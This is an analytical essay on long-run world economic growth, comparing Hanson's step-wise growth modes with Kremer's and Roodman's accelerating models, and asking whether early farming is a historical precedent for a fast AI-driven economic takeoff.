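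In Hanson's model, world growth had hardly begun to change by the time non-shattering ears had become the norm. Most of the acceleration came afterwards, within a couple of millennia. The table would look the same whether domestication had taken three thousand years or three hundred. The objection that wheat took millennia to lose its shattering ears therefore concerns the period covered by the first three rows, before most of the acceleration.

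This supports Hanson less than it may seem to. The model treats the world as a single economy, while the cereal dates come from one region, and by 6300 BCE most of the world's people had probably never seen a farmed field. Slow domestication is also not evidence for the model, because the model would be equally compatible with fast domestication.

The evidence about foragers is a bigger problem for Hanson's model. His hunting mode grows by 0.0003% a year. Zahid and colleagues' estimate for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, 0.041% a year, is about 130 times higher and more than half the rate of the farming mode. Hanson can reply that those foragers were a special case, and that the hunting rate averages over two million years of gains and losses. But if a steady rate exists only as an average, it is harder to call the era a mode with its own growth rate.

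Hanson counts gradual change as evidence for his model. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he says the model predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan as support because its artefacts are typical of much later sites, which suggests that farming villages had much earlier origins.

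That prediction doesn't match the fit. If the farming switch had industry's power of 0.094, the growth rate would have taken about 62,000 years to go from 10% to 90% of its change, which is about as smooth as the blog post describes. Hanson's estimated power of 2.4 gives 2,400 years. Evidence of early villages can't distinguish between these cases, because the farming term exists long before the switch in both. If the same model can accommodate both durations, finding that the transition was gradual is very weak evidence about whether the model is right.

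### Where the model is weak

Only two of the data points, for 5000 and 4000 BCE, fall within the 2,400 years in which the growth rate is supposed to have changed, and only five come before the midpoint of the switch to farming. More than a dozen are from the twentieth century. The power of 2.4 therefore depends on a handful of figures a thousand years or more apart. These are too widely spaced to determine the length of the transition to within a few centuries.

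Hanson's fitting method adds to this problem. He chose the parameters that came closest to the level of output, and a curve can match the level well while getting the growth rate badly wrong. In De Long's series, output rises from $0.37 billion in 10,000 BCE to $0.43 billion in 8000 BCE, or about 0.0075% a year. The fitted model has growth about twenty times slower in those two millennia, but this changes the level in 8000 BCE by only about 15%, which barely worsens the fit. Sharpness depends on growth rates, however. If output really was growing at 0.0075% a year by 9000 BCE, the acceleration had started well before it does in the model.

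The model also has eight adjustable parameters: a starting level and a growth rate for each of the three modes, and a power for each of the two switches. With that many parameters, a smooth curve is bound to fit a series that rises in two broad waves. The low average error shows that the formula can reproduce the series, but it is weak evidence for how many modes there were. Hanson needed four modes to get a comparable fit when he used the plain sum. A best-fitting hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up continuously, did much worse, with an average error of 10%, but it has far fewer parameters.

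The industrial growth rate is also hard to measure, because the transition to it isn't over. By the fitted curve, growth in 2000 had covered only about 45% of the distance from the farming rate to the industrial rate. The fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years has never been observed and is an estimate of where growth would settle in the twenty-third century. Hanson put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years and explained the difference by the long transition.

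What counts as a sharp break also depends on how one counts new products. De Long's preferred series multiplies the growth of output per head since 1800 by about four, to allow for goods that did not exist before, and he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. In that series, world output rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, compared with 19-fold without the adjustment.

Hanson tested the model by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and checking its predictions for the next century. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold rise, very close to the actual 37. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it placed the switch to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. It got the new doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than the dates of transitions.

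Growth since 2000 provides another test of the model. The fitted CES curve implies that world output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, with annual growth reaching nearly 6%. Output only doubled, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Crediting new goods at the rate De Long used for the late twentieth century would raise the actual figure to about 2.3. The four-term sum comes closer, implying about 2.4-fold growth. Two decades is a short test for such a model, and the period included a financial crisis. Still, the curve overpredicted the growth rate, which was supposed to be its reliable part.

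The remaining weakness is that the equation doesn't explain why a new mode appears. Roodman points out that Hanson could have derived the sum of exponentials from a simple system of growth equations but didn't. Roodman also notes that the model assumes each mode has been growing since the start, so the dynamics behind farming and industry would have been present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, though too small to notice.

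Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results for the distant past. At the time of the switch, the farming term is large enough to support about four million people. It doubles every 909 years, so in about 25,000 BCE it supports one person, and before that a fraction of a person. Farming must have started at some point, but the equation doesn't include a starting date.

Hanson suggests that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or a larger economy might make more attempts at finding a new mode, so that one tends to turn up at around a certain size. He also looks for early signs of the industrial mode and finds a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He thinks the new mode may be the spread of knowledge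 among networks of specialists, though he calls the evidence weak. These ideas are reasonable, but the model he fitted assumes that each mode has always existed at a microscopic scale, whereas a threshold would mean that the mode couldn't exist until the economy reached it.

### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson bases his forecast on the observation that each new growth mode was faster than the old by a broadly similar factor. Farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He also includes a case from before there was a human economy, when the brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as that.

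If the next switch brought one of these speed-ups, the 6.3-year doubling time would shrink to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from choosing the CES version. The four-term sum has two smaller speed-ups, into and out of its 58-year mode, and it gives candidates for the next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

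The forecast has changed between versions accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the June 1998 mailing-list post announcing the work, Hanson (1998) predicted that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. By May 2000 his forecast was weeks. In an abstract that seems to belong to the October revision, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he writes that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days. The popular article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from its own figures. Dividing its 15-year doubling time by its speed-ups of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.

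The start date for hunting matters more than any of these revisions. In Hanson's model, the population grows from ten thousand people two million years ago to about four million by 10,000 BCE. If the same growth had taken only 200,000 years, the population would have doubled every 22,000 years. Farming would then have grown 24 times as fast as hunting, and a new mode with the same speed-up over industry would double in about three months. The choice of start date can therefore change the forecast doubling time by a factor of ten.

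The date of the next switch is much less certain than its size. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. If industry had lasted for the same number of doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976, respectively. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072. Counting how much each mode's own term grew while it dominated gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode is likely within a century if faster modes are possible, but he grants that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits.

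Hanson also argues for such a jump without using the fitted curve. Improving one sector can't speed up the whole economy much, because each sector is a small part of it, but about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. Machines that could do most human mental work would therefore affect nearly everything. Hanson expects growth to speed up because people could build these machines much faster than they can raise and educate children, because computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because a larger computer industry would innovate faster. In 2008 he thought the likeliest route was copying human brains in software. This argument supports expecting faster growth after such machines arrive, but the figure of a few weeks still comes from the ratios.

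How quickly the new mode would take over depends on the CES power, which Hanson assumed would be the same as industry's. In his example, the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks once the switch is complete. Growth first departs noticeably from its old rate in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million years ago to 2040. The growth rate takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its change with industry's power, but would take about six weeks with farming's power of 2.4.

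Those two figures are the only part of the forecast that depends on how sharp the farming transition was. The doubling time comes from comparing steady growth rates before and after the transition, and the 909 years would be the same whether the change took two thousand years or six thousand. To lower the ratio between those rates, one would have to show that foragers grew much faster than Hanson supposes, or early farmers much more slowly.

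## Did growth rise in steps or accelerate steadily?

Hanson's ratios make sense only if foragers and farmers each had a steady growth rate. In the rival account, growth sped up more or less continuously as the world economy got bigger, and farming and industry were stretches of one long acceleration. On that view, a bigger economy is enough to speed up growth, without a new mode.

### More people, more ideas

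The usual argument for this account comes from Kremer's 1993 paper. It starts from the fact that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can eventually use all of them. Kremer added Malthus's assumption that population rises to whatever level the available technology can feed. The argument then has four steps.

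1. Output is *A·p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and α is below 1.
2. Population grows until income per head falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. It follows that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Kremer thought land's share of output, 1 − α, was at most about a third. At a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.
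3. Technology grows at the rate *g·p*, where *g* is how inventive each person is.
4. Population therefore grows at the rate *g·p*/(1 − α), which doubles whenever population doubles.

The last step assumes that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, the growth rate rises only with about the two-thirds power of population. Kremer expected the pattern to end eventually, because people have fewer children once incomes are high enough. World population growth did peak at about 2% a year in the 1960s.

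To test the theory, Kremer regressed the growth rate of world population on its level over the past million years. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and he could reject the hypothesis that growth was unrelated to population. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500 and found that those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. Unlike the regression, this comparison doesn't depend on the timing of the world totals.

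### What the exponent *B* means

A more general equation covers Kremer's theory and its competitors:

growth rate = *s·y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the economy or population, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Kremer's simple theory has *B* = 1. If *B* = 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, and growth is exponential.

The table shows what happens to an economy that has just taken 1,000 years to double.

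| | *B* = 0 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a doubling in size on the growth rate | None | Rises by 46% | Doubles |
| Length of the next doubling | 1,000 years | 683 years | 500 years |
| Length of the ninth doubling after that | 1,000 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Time until output is infinite, from the start of the 1,000-year doubling | Never | About 3,150 years | 2,000 years |

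For any *B* above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The time left until that date is 1/(*B* × the current growth rate). In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate has instead halved since the 1960s.

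A curve with *B* above zero can't hold forever, but it might still describe the past. Growth might also speed up again, as the curve implies, before something stops it.

### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's regression treats each period's departure from the curve as a separate error. In reality, a plague shrinks the economy and so slows later growth, while a century of good luck speeds up later growth. David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model that includes these lasting effects. Informally, growth in his model is *s·y*^*B* plus a constant for depreciation plus a random shock at every instant.

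Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives *B* = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting a million years ago, or using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, gives estimates between 0.43 and 0.63. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, *B* was again about half of Kremer's 1.03, still well above zero.

The fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year, and by the formula for the time remaining, an economy growing at that rate with *B* = 0.55 would be about 50 years from infinite output. To be 28 years away, it would have needed to be growing at about 6.5% in 2019. The forecast therefore depends on growth returning to a curve that it had already fallen well below.

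Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as natural resources. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up a stock of resources, and output climbs steeply and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

Chance greatly affects when growth takes off. Of twenty simulated histories starting from actual output in 10,000 BCE, one took off by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE.

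Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asks whether industry was only a bump of this kind. On his graph, which stretches out recent time, farming and industry become "gentle ripples" around a straight line. But a graph that runs from one billion dollars to hundreds of trillions makes most deviations look small, so he also ran a test. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95% of the paths. He repeated this for later dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the four values since 1990 were all low compared with the simulated paths.

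A single result at the 95th percentile proves little, but three in a row above the 90th, followed by a run of low ones, are much harder to attribute to chance, because the model assumes that random variation in one period is independent of the next. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern. The best statistical version of the smooth account therefore fails for the one transition with decent records.

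### The exchange of 2020

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, mostly written before Roodman's paper came out, tests Kremer's claim that growth rose with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel's main objection was that the early population figures are guesses, but he also argued that they give the claim little support even if taken at face value.

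He fitted the equation to data like Kremer's, starting in 10,000 BCE, and added later points one at a time. The estimate of *B* wasn't reliably above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer time intervals more weight, *B* was above zero for most of the period, but almost entirely because of one data point, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that point, there was again no reliable evidence of acceleration until about the Industrial Revolution.

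Garfinkel also explained why a fit to the whole of history is bound to find acceleration. If there had been no growth until 1700 and then steady growth of 2% a year, a regression on that series would still give a *B* well above zero, though the growth rate changed only once. This is a good objection to the regressions in Kremer's paper. It applies less to Roodman's test of 1820, which uses only earlier data, but the result of that test was evidence against the smooth curve anyway.

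Garfinkel leaned towards a one-off "phase transition" around the Industrial Revolution, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began. He argued that if larger populations produce more ideas, it is odd that industry began in Britain while China, about as advanced and with roughly thirty times as many people, saw little technical progress. Countries of similar size have also grown at very different rates. South Korea's growth rate was perhaps ten times North Korea's for much of its history, so something other than scale can hold growth back for decades. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which put a soft ceiling on output per person.

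Christiano replied that Garfinkel was comparing a simple model with a complicated one. Roodman's equation has four parameters. Hanson's sequence of three modes has eight, and a model with twice as many should fit much better even if it is wrong. Christiano thought people took steps seriously only because of a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions, and that Garfinkel couldn't rely on that folklore while dismissing the population figures as guesswork. The data after 1500, which are the best, also fit three exponentials very badly. (Garfinkel answered that he wouldn't expect a messy transition spread across the world to look like a tidy sum of exponentials.)

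Christiano's own evidence for acceleration came from extrapolating population growth backwards. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. In Kremer's table it multiplied about 42 times between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But the result is very sensitive to the population in the year 1. If population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same extrapolation gives a hundredfold increase, which isn't so far from 42. Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to make this difference. So the evidence that growth sped up between farming and industry is weak.

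He also suspected that researchers had dated the start of "intensive" agriculture by the same population surge it was supposed to explain, and Garfinkel conceded this was possible. If so, the surges are still evidence that growth was uneven, but not that a change in farming caused them.

Yet Christiano made an exception for farming, the only supposed break he thought there was good reason to expect in advance. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. Found food fluctuates without much of a trend, while food production can grow steadily from a tiny start. Once people make a lot of food relative to what they find, the growth rate of the total changes. Christiano added that the two kinds of food partly help each other, which blurs the switch. The switch would also be slow, taking about 5,500 years in Hanson's plain sum of exponentials. Christiano used "discontinuity" to mean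 a change in what drives growth, which is compatible with very slow change in farming itself.

Some of this disagreement is about how much weight to give each period of history. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of the economy, so he gives each doubling equal weight. Garfinkel's regressions treat growth rates as samples spread over the years. By Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled nearly nine times in the 11,800 years before 1820 and 6.6 times in the two centuries after. Counting by doublings therefore puts more than two-fifths of the weight on the period after 1820, when growth certainly sped up, while counting by years puts almost none there. I doubt the data can settle which is right, because the choice depends on what one thinks drives acceleration.

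Roodman agreed more with Christiano. He pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer found, but the question in Garfinkel's title depends on whether *B* is above zero. Growth with *B* = 0.55 still reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted this criticism and agreed that he hadn't said clearly enough what would count as confirmation. On that second point, Roodman had argued that any curve fits the data if whatever it fails to explain is treated as error, so comparing curves requires an explicit account of how the errors behave.

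Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that the episodes are all behind us, but he objected to the idea that steps are reassuring. Hanson's steps lead to a next growth mode in which the economy doubles in days or weeks. If one continues the series, the mode after that could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds. Roodman concluded, "So despite departing from the hyperbolic model, we're back to predicting a singularity." Garfinkel largely agreed. If growth has jumped twice, he put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though below what the hyperbolic curve implies.

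Roodman also objected that he had seen no simple equations of motion that produce growth in steps. Garfinkel replied to this kind of concern that economists do have models with a phase transition, such as one in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough. But these models produce a single transition, which the modeller built in. They don't explain why transitions should recur, so they support an industrial step better than they support a forecast of the next one.

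### How abrupt was industry?

We can't tell from the farming figures whether growth jumped. Britain has better records for the Industrial Revolution, including parish registers, wage accounts and rent books, and economic historians have debated them for decades. On the whole, their work has made the Industrial Revolution look slower than it once did.

In an early revision, Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* found that industry grew about a third more slowly in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries than people had thought. Nobody disputed how much Britain produced at the end of this period, so slower growth meant it must have produced more at the start. Harley put industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century at nearly twice the earlier estimate. Nicholas Crafts reached similar conclusions for the whole economy. In 1985 he lowered Charles Feinstein's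 1981 estimate of output growth between 1801 and 1831 from 2.7% a year to 2%.

The famous inventions didn't raise growth more because they affected so little of the economy. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined the 2020 discussion, pointed out that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most output came from farms. Cotton and iron were still small parts of the economy in 1800.

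The revision has held up fairly well. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* estimated productivity from what workers, landowners and owners of capital were paid instead of from quantities of goods, and it also found slow growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth calls the gradual view the new orthodoxy. He says it places the real break in the structure of the economy, as people moved out of farming, rather than in the growth of output or productivity. He also notes that critics think the underlying figures are fragile. Crafts later partly reversed his position in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*. Britain had more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed, so output per industrial worker grew faster afterwards than the revisionists of the 1980s believed,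 though still more slowly than older writers claimed. In a 2021 review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, he described the change as a "gradual acceleration" and not a take-off.

Crafts's 1985 estimates make the Industrial Revolution look gradual only in comparison with older accounts. They show British output growing by about 1% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 2% a year from 1801 to 1831, so the growth rate doubled before the economy had doubled in size. On the smooth curve with *B* = 0.55, an economy has to grow about 3.5-fold before its growth rate doubles. Britain's growth therefore accelerated faster than the curve predicts, at least if we apply the curve to a single country. Roodman and Kremer would object to applying it to Britain alone, since Britain used ideas and markets from all over the world.

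### When did productivity begin to grow?

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) look further back, at England from 1250 to 1870. They use wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. When land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages, so wages and population should move along a single downward-sloping curve while productivity is constant. If productivity rises, the curve shifts up.

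For centuries, England's population and real wages moved along a single curve. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose a lot. Population then recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which couldn't have happened if productivity had grown in between. During the seventeenth century they started to move off the curve.

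Bouscasse and colleagues estimate how steep the curve is from the Black Death and then work out productivity from the shifts.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0 | Never |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | About 350 years |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | About 140 years |

This evidence fits neither account completely. After three and a half centuries without growth, growth clearly began, which looks like a step. It began well before steam power and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. But the growth rate rose again after 1800, so the whole change took more than two hundred years, which looks more like acceleration.

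The method can't show whether growth rose in steps or accelerated steadily, because it assumes steps. It gives productivity one average growth rate in each of three periods. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first change from the data, within the range 1550 to 1800, but chose 1810 for the second. The method would also represent a smooth acceleration as three periods, each with a constant growth rate. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 doesn't refute Kremer either. As Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, the very slow growth that his figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the margin of error.

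Estimates for England also differ widely. An earlier series by Gregory Clark put productivity in the mid-nineteenth century no higher than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose 95% between 1500 and 1850. If historians disagree this much about a country with six centuries of wage records, nobody should expect to date a change in growth in 5000 BCE to the nearest thousand years.

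### Escaping the land

Productivity grew faster after 1810, but not enough to explain the surge in output. Much of the rest, in this analysis, came from land becoming less important. Before steam, most of England's energy came from people, horses and firewood, which all needed land, unlike coal. The table shows energy use in England and Wales in petajoules, using figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

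| | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Everything else | 58 | 85 | 108 | 146 |

Over three centuries, coal grew more than 240-fold, while all other energy sources together grew about 2.5-fold. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, though steam engines became important much later.

Bouscasse and colleagues used land rents to measure the effect on the economy. If land had stayed as important in production, rents should have risen sharply after 1760, as the number of workers and the amount of capital grew rapidly. Rents rose only modestly, so land's share in production must have been falling quickly. When the researchers instead assumed a constant share for land, they got a much larger jump in productivity in 1810.

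Kremer's own equations show why this matters so much. Population there grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, where 1 − α is land's share. If technology improves by 0.2% a year and land's share is a third, population can grow by 0.6% a year in the long run. If land's share falls to a tenth, the same rate of invention supports growth of 2%. Growth can more than triple without anyone becoming more inventive. (In England population adjusted to income slowly, with a half-life of more than a century, so the full effect would take a long time.)

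This is some of the best evidence for Garfinkel's position. It shows the specific limit he had pointed to and a specific way around it. It also fits the gradualists' finding that the structure of the economy changed more than the pace of invention did. The theory that more people produce more ideas may still explain why somebody eventually built a good steam engine. But an equation with constant *s* and *B* assumes a fixed relation between technology and growth, and that relation changed in England.

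### What farming adds

Farming should be the other test, and the usual figures seem at first to favour a step. The table compares growth rates in Kremer's data with the rates the smooth equations give for a world of the same size. The Kremer column uses his regression weighted by interval length. The Roodman column uses his estimates for the million-year series and ignores the random shocks.

| From | Growth in Kremer's data | Kremer's equation | Roodman's equation |
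|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.0045% | 0.002% | 0.015% |
| 5000 BCE | 0.034% | 0.003% | 0.017% |
| 4000 BCE | 0.069% | 0.004% | 0.022% |
| 1000 BCE | 0.139% | 0.026% | 0.07% |
| 1 CE | 0.056% | 0.086% | 0.14% |

Under Kremer's equation, the increase from 4 to 5 million people between 10,000 and 5000 BCE should raise the growth rate by about a quarter, but in the data the rate rises sevenfold. For size alone to explain the sevenfold rise, population would have to grow sevenfold under Kremer's equation, or the economy 34-fold under Roodman's, with *B* = 0.55. By 4000 BCE Kremer's equation gives a growth rate about 18 times too low, and Roodman's gives one about three times too low. Between 1000 BCE and the year 1, the growth rate more than halves while population more than triples. This jump and later decline look like a step followed by a plateau.

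Kremer explained why the figures might show a step whether or not there was one. The discussion in McEvedy and Jones's atlas suggests to him that they had in mind a model in which population rises after a great innovation such as farming, then levels off until the next. He mentions this to show that his data weren't biased in favour of his theory, which is fair. But it also means that nobody can use the same figures as evidence for a step, because the sevenfold jump may only reflect the two historians' belief that farming was a revolution.

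Roodman could test whether industry was a break in the growth trend but not whether farming was, because his method of fitting the model up to a date and forecasting the next point often fails before about 1500, when there are too few observations. The first two points in his data are 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and because he assumed that income per head stayed at about $400 a year, they contain no information beyond the population guesses.

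The slow domestication of cereals, over millennia, also does little to settle the question. Thousands of small improvements spread over many villages fit the view that growth comes from a slow accumulation of ideas, but they also fit Garfinkel's account, in which farmers clear land, acquire draught animals and learn better methods by practice. He sees a break between people who can accumulate such things and foragers, who can't because they move camp, and that break could have taken as long as domestication did.

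The staggered spread of farming favors the smooth account, since it would blur even sharp local changes into a gradual rise in the world total. But communities that had no contact with each other took up cultivation within several thousand years of the end of the ice age, after a far longer period in which hardly anyone had. A warmer, steadier climate would produce that timing, while chance inventions in a slowly growing population wouldn't obviously do so. In all these models, a change of climate is an outside shock.

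Population growth among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado is hard to reconcile with either steps or steady acceleration. Zahid and colleagues estimated that these populations grew at about 0.04% a year for seven thousand years, as fast as Europe's farmers. If that was typical, growth did not step up with farming. But a constant rate also implies *B* = 0, not acceleration, and if population size drives growth, a small population cut off from Eurasia should have grown more slowly than a large one. Kremer has a possible reply. When he noticed signs that growth before 200 BCE was higher than his equation allowed, he suggested that people had been settling new land, which his model leaves out. People in the Americas certainly had been. However, settlement of empty land may also explain some of the early growth usually attributed to farming.

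Both sides rely on the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. It makes farming look like a jump, and it is also why Garfinkel's weighted regression gave a *B* above zero before industry. If the lowest estimate for 10,000 BCE is right, the jump at 5000 BCE disappears, along with most of the evidence that growth was already accelerating before 1700.

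## Is early farming a precedent for a fast takeoff?

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year, and he expects the same pattern at other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. By the general form of this test, history contains a precedent for a fast takeoff if output ever doubled in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less.

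Smooth acceleration can't produce such a case. In the equation with the exponent *B*, each doubling takes 2^*B* times as long as the next, so it takes more than four times as long only if *B* is above 2. Roodman's estimate of *B* is 0.55, and Kremer's is about 1.

### Two cases, both around early farming

In 2020, AI Impacts went through De Long's estimates of world output date by date and found two apparent cases.

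- **4000 to 3000 BCE.** Output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- **10,000 to 4000 BCE.** Output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000.

AI Impacts was less sure of the longer case because there are few figures from before 10,000 BCE. De Long estimates that output rose from $0.31 billion in 25,000 BCE to $0.37 billion in 10,000 BCE. At that pace, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, or longer if growth was even slower earlier.

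No later period counts as a fast takeoff by this test. Output more than doubled in the three centuries after 1300. It had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled in an earlier span of that length. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery. The Industrial Revolution was clearly gradual by this test. In De Long's series, output doubled between 1800 and 1850, but it had already more than doubled between 1600 and 1800.

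Christiano at first said the ratio of four would break any plausible historical precedent. When a commenter pointed out the AI Impacts result, he accepted that he was wrong and now thought a fast takeoff by his definition would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He was also sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the break less sharp.

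### Changing the population figures

De Long's output for these dates is Kremer's population multiplied by an income that hardly changes, so the population guesses determine the result. Kremer has 7 million people in 4000 BCE and 14 million in 3000 BCE. If there were 10 million in 4000 BCE, the population grew by only 40% over the next thousand years instead of doubling, and the case disappears. Ten million is plausible. The U.S. Census Bureau's table of published estimates has only the 7 million for 4000 BCE, but its range for 5000 BCE is 5 to 20 million.

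But this change creates a new case a thousand years earlier. If the figure for 5000 BCE stays at 5 million, the population doubles between 5000 and 4000 BCE without having doubled in the previous 4,000 years.

Raising the figure for 5000 BCE as well only pushes the break further back. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, describe version 3.2 of HYDE, the series that Newberry found nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones. But this version has 4.4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 19 million in 5000 BCE, and the second number is nearly four times McEvedy and Jones's figure. An earlier edition of HYDE has growth of only about 60% between 4000 and 3000 BCE, so the population does not double in that millennium. In version 3.2, however, the population doubles about every 2,400 years after 10,000 BCE. To pass the test, the series would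 need an earlier doubling that took about 9,500 years, at the end of the ice age.

Population estimates for this period are very uncertain. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give a range of under 10,000 to 8.9 million people for 10,000 BCE and 2 to 36 million for 5000 BCE. These ranges are consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to more than three-thousandfold growth.

Still, revising the Neolithic figures mostly shifts the break. Removing it requires lower population figures for foragers. The table works backwards from Kremer's estimate of 7 million people in 4000 BCE and makes each doubling take four times as long as the next, which is just enough to pass the test.

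| Year | Population that just passes (millions) | Kremer's population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 14 |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 7 |
| 8000 BCE | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 24,000 BCE | 1.75 | about 3.4 |
| 88,000 BCE | 0.9 | about 2.5 |

The last two of Kremer's figures are interpolated. Both cases that AI Impacts found would disappear if the world's population was about half of Kremer's figure in 24,000 BCE and somewhat below his figure in 8000 BCE. Errors of that size are quite possible in figures like these.

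Some evidence suggests that Europe's population was small at the height of the ice age. Tallavaara, Luoto and colleagues, in *Human population dynamics in Europe over the Last Glacial Maximum*, simulated the number of foragers in Europe from past climates. Their estimate falls from about 330,000 people 30,000 years ago to 130,000 people about 23,000 years ago, then rises to almost 410,000 by 13,000 years ago. That rise is a doubling about every 6,000 years, and it came before anyone in Europe farmed. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* also models an expansion, starting almost 3,000 years after the ice began to recede.

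This growth in Europe doesn't establish a precedent for the world population's 6,000-year doubling after 10,000 BCE. Europe's gain of 280,000 people is only 7% of a world population of 4 million, and Europe was unusually exposed to the ice. Most of the gain was also recovery from an earlier decline, and over the full 17,000 years Europe's population rose by only about a quarter. If we discount the growth after 1300 because it followed a decline, we should discount some of Europe's earlier growth too.

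Evidence from the places where farming began supports the same conclusion, but less precisely. Washington University in St. Louis' *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (2018) reports, based on a model of population density at 12 centres of origin, that farming began while conditions were improving and people were living more densely. Some growth therefore came before farming, but this doesn't show whether the world's population had doubled.

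On current figures, early farming is a precedent for a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. The 4000 BCE date is fragile, but the finding that some break occurred near the end of the ice age is more robust.

### Why steady growth can fail the test

Such a break can happen without a sudden change in farming. The simplest model uses Christiano's division of food into what people find and what they make. Suppose foraging output is constant, and farming output starts tiny and doubles every 909 years, as in Hanson's fit. Total output is the sum of the two.

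1. Set foraging output to 1 and let farming output be *A*. Let *r* be the factor by which farming grows in *n* years.
2. Total output doubles over the next *n* years if 1 + *rA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*r* − 2). This is when the first *n*-year doubling begins.
3. Before that, over the previous 4*n* years, farming grew from *A*/*r*⁴, which is close to nothing, to *A*. Total output therefore grew from about 1 to 1 + *A*.
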